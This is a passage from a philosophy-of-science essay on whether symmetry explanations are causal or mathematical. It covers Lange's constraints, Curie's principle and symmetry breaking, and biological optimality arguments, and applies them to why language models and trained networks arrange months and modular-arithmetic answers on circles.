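Lifting the body in the fluid takes less force than the $M_bg$ it would take without the fluid. The fluid therefore supplies the difference, which is the weight of the displaced fluid.

The energy argument doesn't show how the fluid pushes, but Lange argues that it can explain why the fluid doesn't start to circulate by itself, which the pressure explanation takes for granted. Newton's second law would allow a force that set every undisturbed fluid circulating. We could explain the absence of such a force by using the law of gravity to show that gravity doesn't do this, the law of electricity to show that electricity doesn't, and so on. On that explanation, energy conservation is a *coincidence*, in Lange's term, because each force conserves energy for its own reason. If energy conservation is instead a *constraint*, it limits which forces there could have been, and all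 the forces fail to set the fluid circulating for the same reason.

Lange asks whether energy would still have been conserved if there had been additional kinds of force. If it would, energy conservation is a constraint. If it might not have been, energy conservation is a coincidence, even though it follows from the laws of nature. Similarly, a symmetry can be a requirement on the laws or a byproduct of them. Lange thinks a symmetry explains the corresponding conservation law only if it is a requirement, and he leaves it to physicists to determine which symmetries are requirements.

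The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If energy conservation is a coincidence, the fact that all known forces conserve energy is no evidence that a newly discovered force will. Lange compares this to learning that all the other families on a street have two children. If the pattern is accidental, it is no evidence that the family on the corner does too. Early twentieth-century physicists were reluctant to conclude that radioactivity violates energy conservation, which suggests that they didn't regard the law as a coincidence.

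Two objections concern whether physics contains the distinction in the form Lange needs. Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*, asks whether the symmetry that is supposed to explain a conservation law belongs to the equations of motion or to the action (a quantity calculated for a whole path, from which the equations follow). The symmetry of the action and the conservation law each follow from the other, so Shi argues that the symmetry isn't the more necessary of the two. The symmetry of the equations doesn't entail the conservation law by itself, and Shi doubts that it explains the law. For example, the equation for a ball slowing down in syrup is the same at all times, but the ball loses energy. Lange sets friction aside because it isn't a fundamental force.

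Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, accepts the distinction between constraints and coincidences but denies that each law is really one or the other. Lange compares a constraint to a minimum-sentence law, which would explain why two judges gave two offenders the same sentence. Andersen points out that we can look up whether a minimum sentence exists, but there is no independent record of whether a law of nature is a constraint. In her view, physicists can use one law as a constraint in one theoretical setting and as a coincidence in another. She compares this to a line drawing of a cube that we can see as coming out of the page or going into it.

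### Dependence without intervention

French and Saatsi defend a rival to Lange's account. On Woodward's interventionist account, a causal explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Alexander Reutlinger, and Saatsi with Mark Pexton, are among those who extended this idea to non-causal explanations. On the resulting counterfactual-dependence account, a symmetry explains a fact if the fact would have been different had the symmetry been different, whether or not anyone could intervene on the symmetry.

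If a planet orbits a perfectly spherical star, the star's pull on it depends only on distance, so the planet's angular momentum is constant and its orbit stays in one plane. If the star were flattened at the poles, only the part of the angular momentum about the star's axis would be constant, and the plane of a tilted orbit would slowly turn. We could in principle cause this change by redistributing the star's mass, but we couldn't make the star round by changing what stays constant in the orbit. In this case, at least, the star's symmetry explains why angular momentum is constant, and not the reverse.

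For the universe as a whole, nobody can intervene on the symmetries of the laws. French and Saatsi think we can still say how the conserved quantities would differ if the symmetries were different, and they count this as a non-causal explanation. But the two-way derivation also lets us say how the symmetries would differ if the conserved quantities were different. To favour explaining the conserved quantities by the symmetries, they rely on the analogy with smaller systems such as the planet, which seems the weakest step in their argument.

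Lange holds that a constraint explains a result because the result would have held whatever forces there had been, whereas French and Saatsi look for what the result depends on. Their account handles the balance and the planet more naturally. It is less useful for explaining why quite different force laws share a symmetry, and they suggest that this question may have no scientific answer.

### Curie's principle

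These accounts leave open whether a symmetric cause must have a symmetric effect. In 1894, the physicist Pierre Curie, who was studying crystals, stated that the symmetries of causes must reappear in their effects, but that the effects may be more symmetric than the causes.

Castellani and Ismael (2015), in *Which Curie's Principle?*, set out a short proof by Alan Chalmers. Suppose a law $f$ turns each cause $C$ into an effect $E=f(C)$, and let $T$ be a transformation such as a rotation. Assume that $T$ leaves the cause unchanged, so $T(C)=C$. Assume also that the law respects $T$, which means that transforming the cause and then applying the law gives the same result as applying the law and then transforming the effect. Then

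$$T(E)=T(f(C))=f(T(C))=f(C)=E.$$

Norton (2016), in *Curie's Truism*, regards Curie's principle as nearly empty, because it succeeds or fails according to what we choose to call the cause and the effect. For example, a ball that starts out moving horizontally falls along a curved path. If we count only the moving ball as the cause, we can rotate the cause about the ball's initial line of travel without changing it, but the path lacks this symmetry, so the principle fails. If we also count the gravitational field as part of the cause, only a mirror symmetry remains, and the path has it too, so the principle holds. Norton denies that either choice is the correct one.

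The principle can still guide the search for an asymmetry's source. Earman, in *Curie's Principle and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, treats the principle as almost true by definition, but notes that an asymmetric outcome must have one of three sources: an asymmetric starting state, a law that lacks the symmetry, or a failure of determinism. Castellani and Ismael apply the same reasoning to a frog's egg. The egg starts as a seemingly uniform sphere but develops a head and a tail, so biologists know to look for a hidden asymmetry in the egg or its surroundings.

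Roberts (2012), in *The simple failure of Curie's Principle*, gives a counterexample that involves running time backwards. A compressed spring has no momentum just before its release, so reversing time leaves its state unchanged. A moment later the spring is moving, and reversing time would flip the direction of its motion. The later state is therefore not symmetric under time reversal, even though the spring's laws are, in the usual sense. Castellani and Ismael reply that time reversal, as physicists usually define it, isn't a symmetry in the sense that the principle requires. The second assumption in the proof above fails for time reversal, which turns forward evolution into backward evolution. This exception doesn't affect transformations that relabel things, such as shifting the months.

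A more relevant challenge is *symmetry breaking*, in which an outcome is less symmetric than the conditions that produced it. Earman discusses a bead that slides without friction on a vertical hoop spinning about its vertical diameter. At low speeds, the bead rests at the bottom. Above a critical speed, about 1.6 turns per second for a hoop of radius 10 centimetres, the bottom becomes unstable and there are two equally stable resting places, one on each side. We then expect the bead to move up one side, although nothing in the set-up favours left or right.

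In theory, a bead exactly at rest at the bottom would stay there. A real bead is always slightly off centre, and the spinning amplifies the displacement. Earman suggests describing many trials by a distribution of small starting displacements, which would explain how often the bead goes each way. If left and right displacements are equally common, the bead will go left half the time.

Norton makes a similar point about radioactive decay. An atom that is the same in every direction emits a particle in one direction. The principle fails if we take the effect to be the single decay, but holds if we take it to be the probability distribution over directions, because all directions are equally likely. Brading, Castellani and Teh (2023), in *Notes to Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*, mention the mathematicians Ian Stewart and Martin Golubitsky's "Extended Curie's principle", in which a symmetric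 cause produces one member of a symmetric set of effects.

### Two symmetries in training

The cyclic symmetry of text is like the equal forces on the balance in that it is a pattern in the inputs, here the training data, and could have been otherwise. Statistics about historical years don't have it, and an editor could remove it from the months by deleting most mentions of, say, August near July. It doesn't limit what people could write in the way a constraint, in Lange's sense, limits what forces there could be. Exact cyclic symmetry is also more than the result needs, as mirror symmetry is on the balance, since the months form a recognisable circle even though their statistics are only roughly cyclic.

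The balance also depends on a symmetry in the law of torques. Equal forces keep it still only because the law is the same for both arms. For the months, the corresponding symmetry is that training applies the same rule to every token. If a programmer made December's vector learn ten times more slowly than the others, perfectly cyclic data could produce a lopsided arrangement.

A language model receives each token as an arbitrary identity number with its own row of weights. If we swap the identity numbers of "January" and "June" throughout the corpus, and swap their rows in the starting weights, training will produce the same model with those two rows swapped. This symmetry holds for any corpus, symmetric or not, so it is much more like the time symmetry of physical laws than the cyclic symmetry of the text is. Andersen's objection doesn't apply to it either, because we can read the training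 code and check whether it singles out any token. But it limits only what this kind of training can do, and other kinds are possible. It can also fail before training starts, for instance if the tokenizer splits one month's name in two and leaves the others whole.

From these two symmetries, we can derive an exact version of Curie's principle for training. Let $A(D,W)$ be the model that training produces from text $D$, in a given order, and starting weights $W$. Let $\sigma$ be the relabelling that moves every month forward by one. Since the training rule is the same for every token,

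$$A(\sigma D,\sigma W)=\sigma A(D,W).$$

Suppose also that the random choice of starting weights is unbiased, so $\sigma W$ is as likely as $W$. No finite text stays the same when every "January" becomes "February", but the process that generates the text may be symmetric, so that $\sigma D$ is as likely as $D$. If the text and the weights are chosen independently, the model $A(D,W)$ then has the same probability distribution as $\sigma A(D,W)$, so over many training runs any outcome will be as common as the same outcome with all the months moved forward by one. But a single run need not be symmetric. Training resembles the bead more than the atom, because the starting weights and the order of the text determine the outcome.

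For simple word embeddings, a single training run is usually symmetric too, because the starting weights affect only the orientation of the circle of months, and moving every month forward by one just rotates the circle by 30 degrees.

But an embedding with too few dimensions can break the symmetry. Suppose the months are the whole vocabulary, the kernel is exponential with $q=0.6$, and the embedding has only two dimensions. The strongest mode is the constant one, with eigenvalue 4.0, and it takes up one dimension. The two once-round waves both have eigenvalue 2.00, but the remaining dimension can hold only one of them or one mixture of the two. All mixtures fit the data equally well, so the starting weights determine which one is learned. One run may place January and July at opposite ends of a line, with February and December at the same point, while another places April and October at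 the ends. No single run is cyclically symmetric, although the collection of all runs is. With a third dimension, both waves fit and the months form a circle again.

### Fifty-six equivalent frequencies

Networks that learn modular addition show symmetry breaking in training more clearly. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of all such sums and worked out how it solved the rest.

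The network places each number $n$ on circles, at the angle $2\pi kn/113$ for a few whole numbers $k$, which are called frequencies. Using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, it combines the angles of the two inputs $a$ and $b$. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a sum of terms

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. Using several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones much more clearly.

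There are 56 different frequencies, because $k$ and $113-k$ describe the same pair of sine and cosine waves. Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 113, only shuffles the numbers, because 113 is prime, and it preserves all correct sums, since $3a+3b=3(a+b)$. But it changes the frequencies. A wave of frequency 14, read at $3n$ instead of $n$, is a wave of frequency 42. A suitable multiplier can turn any frequency into any other, so all 56 are equivalent for this task.

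The main network in the 2023 study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and networks with other random starts used other small sets. The Curie-style claim is therefore about how often each set occurs. If the training sums and starting weights are drawn without bias, the set {14, 35, 41, 42, 52} must occur exactly as often as {8, 10, 13, 42, 43}, which we get by multiplying each frequency by 3. If networks use five frequencies on average, each of the 56 possible frequencies should appear in about 9 per cent of runs.

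The symmetry doesn't explain why each network uses only a few frequencies, since a network that used all 56 equally would be symmetric too. That must depend on other features of training, such as the penalty on large weights that Nanda and colleagues used. The symmetry also doesn't explain why one network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. To explain that, we would have to cite the network's starting weights and the particular sums it was trained on, just as we cite the bead's small displacement to explain why it went left.

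Later work found that the networks are more alike than their different frequencies suggest. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared transformers with simpler networks and concluded that they all implement one algorithm. They describe it as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The number of frequencies that deeper networks need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The description of the algorithm applies to any suitable set of frequencies, so multiplying all the numbers by 3 doesn't affect it.

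Training on the months involves no such choice. Multiplying the months' positions by 5, modulo 12, also just reorders them, and it swaps the once-round circle with the one that goes round five times. If the kernel were symmetric under this change, the two circles would be equally strong. But the change moves neighbouring months five steps apart, and neighbours appear together much more often than months that far apart. The once-round circle is therefore much stronger. Different models favour the same circle because the text has cyclic symmetry but lacks this further symmetry.

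## Is the circle explained as an optimum, as traits are in biology?

Language models that start from different random weights still arrange the months in a circle. Biologists often find the same trait in populations with different histories, and they can explain this by showing that the trait is the best available under certain constraints. Philosophers call this an optimality explanation. Training also moves towards an optimum, since each step is meant to lower a loss, so perhaps the months form a circle because no other arrangement predicts text as well under the same constraints. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether such explanations are causal and whether the standard examples are good.

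### Sons, cicadas and wax

In most species with two sexes, about half of the young are male. Ronald Fisher explained this in 1930 without relying on how any particular animal's body determines the sex of its young. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many children as the females.

Suppose a generation consists of 250 sons and 750 daughters, who produce 1,500 children. The average son then has six children and the average daughter has two. Parents with ten young can expect 60 grandchildren if all ten are sons, but only 20 if all are daughters. An inherited tendency to have sons will therefore spread until sons are no longer the rarer sex. If daughters are rarer, the same reasoning favours daughters, so the population returns to equal numbers from either side. (Strictly, parents' total spending on each sex becomes equal. If a son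 costs twice as much to raise as a daughter, there will be two daughters for every son.)

*Equilibrium explanation*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (1983), uses Fisher's argument as its main example of an equilibrium explanation. An ordinary causal explanation would describe how a particular population reached its present sex ratio, perhaps from a large surplus of daughters. Fisher's argument shows that the population would have reached that ratio from almost any starting point. Sober concluded that the explanation isn't causal, because it doesn't describe what actually happened.

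Fisher's argument explains the sex ratio of a population better than the mix of sons and daughters in any one family. When the sexes are equally common, every mix brings the same expected number of grandchildren, so half the parents could have only sons and the other half only daughters. Similarly, explaining a pattern across models doesn't explain the details of a single model.

In the other two standard examples, the optimum comes from a mathematical theorem. Periodical cicadas emerge from underground as adults every 13 or 17 years, depending on the species. In *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, the philosopher Alan Baker (2009) defended his earlier claim that these periods have a mathematical explanation, because 13 and 17 are prime. If a cicada with a 12-year cycle once emerges in the same year as predators with cycles of two, three, four and six years, it will meet all of them every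 time. A cicada with a 13-year cycle will meet them only every 26, 39, 52 and 78 years, respectively. Two cycles coincide as rarely as possible when their lengths have no common factor except 1, and a prime number has no other factor in common with any smaller number.

Lyon and Colyvan (2007), in *The Explanatory Power of Phase Spaces*, gave a similar explanation of why honeycomb cells are hexagonal. The biological part is that selection favours bees that use less wax, because they waste less energy. The mathematical part is a theorem: Thomas Hales proved in 1999 that a hexagonal grid divides a flat surface into regions of equal area with the shortest total length of walls. It needs about 7 per cent less wall than a grid of squares and 18 per cent less than a grid of equilateral triangles.

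Lange counts both explanations as causal, but he thinks each contains a narrower fact with a distinctively mathematical explanation. One is that cicadas with prime cycles tend to meet periodic predators less often. The other is that bees couldn't divide a flat comb into equal cells with less wax than hexagons require. The theorem about hexagons explains the second fact, but it doesn't by itself explain why bees build hexagons.

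Lange doesn't call an explanation mathematical just because one part of it is. For example, a drop of weightless liquid is stable when it is a sphere, and the explanation uses the theorem that a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume. But the explanation also relies on the forces between molecules.

### Is an optimality model a model of causes?

An optimality model lists the available options and the constraints, defines what counts as better, and calculates the best option. It usually leaves out genetics and history. Angela Potochnik argued in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality* (2007) that this can be a strength. On her view, the model represents an important causal relationship, how the environment affects which variants do well, and because it omits the genetics, it can cover populations whose genetics differ. Optimality explanations are then causal explanations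 that leave out much of the detail.

Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models do not represent the causes accurately, even in part. They are so heavily idealised, for example by assuming infinitely large populations, that they can't be simplified descriptions of real selection. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Rice and Robert Batterman used Fisher's argument to develop an alternative. They argued that the model explains the ratio in real populations because the model and the populations belong to a large class of systems that behave alike in this respect, whatever their other differences. A complete explanation also has to show why those differences don't matter.

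Part of this dispute depends on how much a causal explanation must include. If sons came to need more resources to raise, the sex ratio would change, so on the interventionist account the resources a son needs relative to a daughter are a cause of the ratio, and Fisher's argument identifies this cause correctly. The argument doesn't describe how any population reached the ratio, so if a causal explanation must do that, Sober is right that this one isn't causal. But on Lange's broader definition, an explanation is causal if it works by describing the network of causes and effects, and Fisher's argument seems to do this by showing that selection pushes the ratio back from either side. This reply doesn't answer Rice, whose objection concerns models that describe the network wrongly.

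### When the optimum is not the reason

A trait can be optimal without having spread for that reason. Wakil and Justus (2017), in *Mathematical Explanation and the Biological Optimality Fallacy*, argue that the standard accounts of cicadas and honeycombs overlook this by assuming that mathematical optimality drove selection for the traits.

The evidence is thin for cicadas. Nobody has direct evidence that periodical cicadas ever had predators with regular cycles, and fossils are unlikely to provide it. Many other cicadas have cycles that are not prime. Periodical cicadas also sometimes emerge four years early or late, which is the difference between 13 and 17, so the prime cycles may have come from delays in development.

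The honeycomb is a weaker example of an optimum than a flat drawing of hexagons suggests, because real cells have depth. Räz (2020), in *The Silent Hexagon*, points out that bees build two layers of cells back to back and close the bottom of each cell with three rhombi. In 1964, László Fejes Tóth proved that a bottom made of two hexagons and two rhombi always has a smaller surface than the three rhombi. The saving is less than 0.35 per cent of the area of the cell's opening, so it may not be worth the extra precision, or bees may be unable to build the better shape.

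The physicists Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan made a double layer of soap bubbles between glass plates in 1994. When the foam contained little liquid, the bubbles took Fejes Tóth's shape. Adding more liquid made the bubbles switch suddenly to the shape that bees build. A team of biologists later reported that bees warm the wax until it flows into hexagons around their bodies. Others filmed the bees with infrared cameras, found that the wax stayed too cool to flow, and saw the bees shaping it with their mandibles.

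Räz concludes that an optimal structure doesn't determine which optimization process produced it. The hexagons in a honeycomb might come from selection for saving wax, from surface tension in warm wax, or from both. The same problem arises for the circle of months, because a circle could be optimal for more than one loss. The proof about word embeddings concerns a loss on pairs of nearby words, whereas language models learn to predict the next token.

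### The best possible last layer

Nobody can calculate the optimum for a whole language model. In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) calculated it for a simplified version of the last step. Before that step, a model turns the preceding text into a single vector, the context embedding. In the last step, it multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token, to get a score for each token called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

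A layer-peeled model ignores how the rest of the network computes the context embeddings. It treats the embeddings and the output matrix as variables we can choose freely, as long as the sum of the squared entries in each stays within a fixed limit. We choose them to make the predicted probabilities match the real ones as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

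Du and colleagues apply this to small sets of tokens, such as the days of the week. In one example, "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" is followed by Tuesday in 50 per cent of cases, Wednesday in 30 per cent and Thursday in 20 per cent. If the starting day changes, the percentages shift with it, so the target probabilities have cyclic symmetry. Unlike the kernel for months, these probabilities don't have to be the same forwards and backwards.

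The theorem is that every optimal solution has the same symmetry. The logit for a day depends only on how many days it comes after the starting day, and the dot product of two days' output rows depends only on how far apart the days are. The proof has three main steps:

1. Take any table of logits, shift all the days by the same number of steps, and do this for all seven shifts. Because the target is symmetric, each shifted table has the same loss. Cross-entropy is convex, which means that the average of the seven tables can't have a higher loss than the original. The average is symmetric.
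2. The budget needed to produce a table of logits depends on the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Averaging can't increase this sum, so the symmetric table is also affordable.
3. An asymmetric table with the same loss as its symmetric average would use more of the budget than necessary. The researchers assume that every optimal solution uses up the whole budget, so an asymmetric table can't be optimal.

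Step 1 prevents the symmetry breaking that occurs when an embedding has too few dimensions. The theorem requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, so the symmetric solution always fits.

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a circle. The argument for circulant matrices shows that the output rows consist of waves around the week, but it doesn't determine which waves are strong. In the project example, the target's waves have strengths of 0.77 for the wave that goes round once, 0.33 for twice and 0.36 for three times. The budget limits the total strength of the waves in the logits, so if it is small enough, only the strongest wave appears and the days lie on a flat circle in calendar order. With a larger budget, the other waves can appear too.

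The result is different for a prompt with one right answer, such as "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is". All the waves in the target are then equally strong. If we match each starting day with its correct answer, the seven pairs are interchangeable, and the optimum puts all seven days at equal distances from each other, an arrangement called a simplex. Three points form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron, as the four seasons do with the flat kernel. A simplex of $m$ points needs $m-1$ dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between any two output rows is $-1/(m-1)$.

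Du and colleagues prove that a simplex is optimal whenever the target has full permutation symmetry, meaning that any reordering of the tokens leaves the set of target distributions unchanged. They suggest that this roughly holds for words such as "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" in sentences about pets. The theorem also covers smaller groups of reorderings, if they can turn any ordered pair of different tokens into any other. Shifting the days can't turn the pair Monday and Tuesday into Monday and Thursday, which is why cyclic symmetry allows more shapes.

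They then looked for these patterns in three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral 7B and RWKV7, a recurrent network. They report that the output rows for "fork", "knife", "plate", "cup" and "glass" resemble a simplex, and that the dot products for the weekdays depend mainly on the distance between the days. But a simplex would also pass the weekday test perfectly, because its dot products are the same at every distance. The test supports the claim about symmetry but is weak evidence for a circle.

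### What plays the part of selection?

The theorem about the last layer has the same place in an explanation as the theorem about hexagons:

| | Honeycomb | Last layer of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to minimise | Wax | Prediction loss |
| Constraint | Cells of equal area | Budget for the size of the weights |
| Mathematical result | Hexagons are best | A cyclic target requires a cyclic arrangement |
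| Process that moves towards the optimum | Natural selection | Gradient descent |

In Lange's terms, the theorem explains only why no asymmetric arrangement within the budget predicts the days as well as the symmetric one. To explain why Mistral 7B has the symmetric one, we also need the process in the last row.

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and pass on their traits, whereas gradient descent changes a single model. In one respect, the optimality explanation is safer for models than for bees, because programmers write the training loss into the code, while biologists have to infer what selection favoured. Wakil and Justus's objection therefore has less force here, but it still applies in part because the loss in the code is for all text, and the budget and the small set of days are part of the researchers' simplification.

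The theorem describes only the optimum, and training may stop short of it. The convexity in the proof also implies that, in the simplified model, any solution within the budget whose loss is nearly the lowest possible has nearly symmetric logits (apart from a constant added to all the logits for one prompt, which doesn't affect the probabilities). But if the loss is well above its minimum, the theorem doesn't restrict the shape. In the equations for word embeddings, slightly asymmetric data can make the months lie almost along a line partway through training, even though they end up close to a circle.

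The simplified model also leaves out most of the language model. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the full problem doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Du and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with how stable the result is when the symmetry is only approximate.

Fisher's argument explains how a population away from the optimum moves towards it, which this theorem does not do. The growth equation for word embeddings is closer to Fisher's argument, because each mode with a positive eigenvalue approaches a final strength that doesn't depend on its starting value, as long as that value is small and positive. We therefore have something like an equilibrium explanation of the circle in simple word embeddings. For the last layer of a language model, we have only a proof about where the optimum lies.

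### A circle in place of 96 dimensions

Which arrangement is optimal depends on what we penalize. In modular addition, for example, every sum has exactly one right answer, so if the context embeddings could be chosen freely, the answers would be interchangeable and the best output rows would form a simplex. For addition modulo 97, the simplex would have 96 dimensions. Classifiers tend to reach such a simplex late in training, an effect known as neural collapse.

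Tan, Gai and Zhang (*Beyond Neural Collapse*, 2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 97 and found that its output rows and embeddings each lay on a circle in two dimensions. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles for addition modulo 113, which is only ten dimensions. Tan and colleagues explain the circle as a trade-off. The simplex separates the answers better, which lowers the prediction loss, but it needs larger weights.

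For $K$ answers, each with an output row of length 1, they measure the cost of the weights by the sum of the output matrix's singular values. This is $\sqrt{2K}$ for the circle and $\sqrt{K(K-1)}$ for the simplex. With 97 answers, the costs are 13.9 and 96.5. The circle's prediction loss is higher by only about 0.24 if the logits are of moderate size. The circle therefore has the lower total as soon as the penalty on the cost, $\lambda$, exceeds

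$$\frac{0.236}{96.5-13.9}\approx 0.0029.$$

The same comparison for twelve answers gives a threshold of about 0.026, so a circle needs a stronger penalty when there are fewer answers. The threshold also rises with larger logits, to about 0.030 for 97 answers when the logits are ten times as large.

The conclusion depends on what training penalises. If it penalises only the sum of the squares of the output matrix's entries, the circle and the simplex incur the same penalty, because all the rows have length 1. The simplex is then better however strong the penalty is. The circle gains its advantage when the output matrix is the product of two matrices and training penalises both, because using many dimensions then increases the penalty. Tan and colleagues also compare only two arrangements, so they haven't shown that the circle is the best possible.

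They supplement the comparison with an account of how training reaches the circle. In their account, the output rows first settle into a plane. Because the loss affects the embeddings only through the output rows, it then moves the embeddings only within a matching plane, while the penalty on large weights shrinks any part of them outside that plane. This doesn't fully explain why the output rows settle into a plane, since the proof that they are evenly spaced assumes they already have.

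The circle of months learned from ordinary text can be explained without this trade-off. Neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so the wave that completes one cycle over the year is already the strongest in the statistics. In modular addition, the answers 5 and 6 are as different under the loss as 5 and 50, so the circle has to come from the structure of addition and the penalty on the weights.

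### Hexagons in the brain

Researchers have argued about a similar optimum in the brain. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. The laboratory of Edvard and May-Britt Moser discovered them in rats in 2005. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches one of many places in a room. These places form a hexagonal lattice, in which each place has six equally distant neighbours. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help animals track their position from their own movements, a process called path integration.

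Several teams found similar patterns in networks that they had trained on path integration. Ben Sorscher, Gabriel Mel, Surya Ganguli and Samuel Ocko explained why in *A Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells through the Lens of Pattern Formation* (2019). Their networks had to reproduce the activity of place cells, neurons that each fire in one part of a room. The derivation goes as follows:

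1. The best internal representation is built from the strongest modes of the matrix that says how similar the place cells' activity is at each pair of positions.
2. If this similarity depends only on the displacement between the positions, the modes are waves across the room, just as the modes for the months are waves around the year.
3. The shape of the place cells' responses determines which wavelength is strongest. Waves of that wavelength are equally strong in every direction, so many patterns are equally good.
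4. If the network's units can't have negative activity, as real firing rates can't, the tie breaks in favour of three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees. Their sum is a hexagonal lattice.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this work in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that most learned path integration but few developed grid cells. The grids appeared when researchers chose particular targets, such as place cells whose activity dips below its normal level in a ring around their preferred place, and the researchers' choices also determined the grid's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids came from these choices and not from path integration.

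Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied the same year in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators* that their theory predicts both the successes and the failures, since under the theory grids need a suitable target as well as non-negative activity. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that this supports their own point, because the targets have nothing to do with path integration. They also found that the theory describes trained networks only loosely.

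Although their titles suggest a sharper disagreement, both sides accept that changing the target can remove the grids even when the network still solves the task. The theory may therefore explain why a network with a certain target has a hexagonal pattern, but it doesn't explain why rats have one unless something in the rat's brain imposes a similar target. Similarly, the theorem about hexagons doesn't by itself explain the honeycomb.

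This problem is smaller for the months in word embeddings, because Karkada and colleagues measured the kernel in Wikipedia instead of choosing it. It is greater for the theorem of Du and colleagues, who assumed that the targets are cyclic and didn't measure them in text. Text may not fit that assumption, because a project that starts on a Friday probably rarely finishes on a Saturday.

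## Is the symmetry explanation of the circle causal or mathematical?

An explanation of the months' circle has to draw on what people write, how training works and the theorem about cyclic matrices. Because these are different kinds of facts, whether the explanation is causal or mathematical depends on which of the four questions we ask. The theorem and the symmetry of the data are fairly easy to classify, but the single model and the pattern across models are harder, mostly because of condition (c), that training yields embeddings built from the leading modes.

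### The two easier questions

The explanation of why the strongest modes of a cyclic matrix with a falling kernel trace a circle is mathematical. It cites no causes, and the result holds for train fares as well as for months. The only doubt is about the direction of the explanation, because the theorem's converse is also true. If the modes of a symmetric matrix are waves around the cycle, in pairs with equal eigenvalues, the matrix must be cyclic. Most people would still say that the symmetry explains the waves. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* discusses a proposal that could support them, on which facts about simpler concepts explain facts about more complex ones. Symmetry seems to be the simpler concept here, since explaining what it means for a shift to leave a table unchanged takes one sentence, and defining a Fourier coefficient takes longer.

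The explanation of why the statistics of text are cyclic is causal. The Earth's axis is tilted, so the weather changes over the year, and people write about snow in the months when it snows. They also share a calendar in which January follows December. These facts could have been different. The hidden-variable model derives the symmetry mathematically, but it starts from a shared seasonal profile, which is a fact about writers.

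The circle depends partly on where the writers live. Weather words peak at opposite times of year in the northern and southern hemispheres. If half of all English text came from each, "ski" would appear near "July" as often as near "January", and the once-a-year part of the link between month names and weather words would cancel out. Only the twice-a-year part would remain, along with links to words with fixed dates, such as "Christmas". The statistics could still be perfectly cyclic, but weather words would no longer help to arrange the months in a circle.

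### The argument for a mathematical explanation

Now take a single model, such as Gemma 2 2B, and ask why its months form a circle. The argument that the explanation is mathematical goes like this:

1. If the four conditions hold for a model and its training text, the months form a circle in calendar order.
2. This conditional is a theorem, and a theorem is more necessary than any causal law.
3. The four conditions hold for Gemma 2 2B.
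4. So the circle in Gemma 2 2B has an explanation by constraint. Given the conditions, no causal process could have produced a different arrangement.

The first premise is true, at least when the departures from exact symmetry are small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues. But it is true partly because the conditions already include much of the conclusion. Condition (c) is that the embeddings consist of the leading modes, so little remains to prove once we add that the once-round waves are the leading modes.

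The second premise is also true, but the necessity applies to the whole conditional. It is necessary that if today is Tuesday, then tomorrow is Wednesday, but not that tomorrow is Wednesday. In the same way, the theorem makes it necessary that a model has the circle if it meets the conditions, but leaves open whether any model meets them.

To reach the conclusion, then, one must also show either that the conditions are more necessary than causal laws or that they are presupposed in the question, as the seven bridges are in the question about Königsberg. The conditions are not more necessary than causal laws, since people could have written differently and Google could have built a model with far fewer dimensions. So one must show that they are presupposed in the question.

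The question takes the calendar for granted, because "in calendar order" would otherwise make no sense. But a cyclic calendar doesn't guarantee cyclic statistics, and somebody can ask why Gemma's months form a circle without having heard of co-occurrence. Telling them that the statistics are cyclic, and that neighbouring months appear together most often, would give them much of the answer, so conditions (a) and (b) are part of the explanans. Since these conditions hold for causal reasons, the explanation of the circle in Gemma is at least partly causal, whatever we decide about training.

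### Is training like the bridges?

Lange might still reply that training is constitutive of a trained model, so anyone who asks about the model takes its training for granted. Povich's complaint that the notion of being constitutive is obscure applies here, because it is hard to say what is constitutive of a language model. The earlier test avoids this problem by checking whether the question would no longer arise if the condition failed.

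Suppose Gemma's circle came from a penalty on large weights, like the circle in the network of Tan and colleagues that learned addition modulo 97, and not from the modes of the co-occurrence matrix. The months would still form a circle and we could still ask why, but the symmetry explanation would be wrong. By contrast, if one of Königsberg's seven bridges collapsed, we could no longer ask why nobody can cross all seven. Condition (c) is therefore part of the explanans too.

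The assumption that the vectors in Gemma are the leading modes of a cyclic matrix resembles the fact about distances in Lange's example of the planets more than it resembles the bridges, because it needs explaining itself. If it holds, the vectors must lie on circles, but we still need to know why it holds. Researchers on training treat this as an open problem. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept assumptions about a network's weights as temporary tools, but want theorists eventually to derive them from a description of training. Dhruva Karkada, who led the work on the months, co-wrote the paper.

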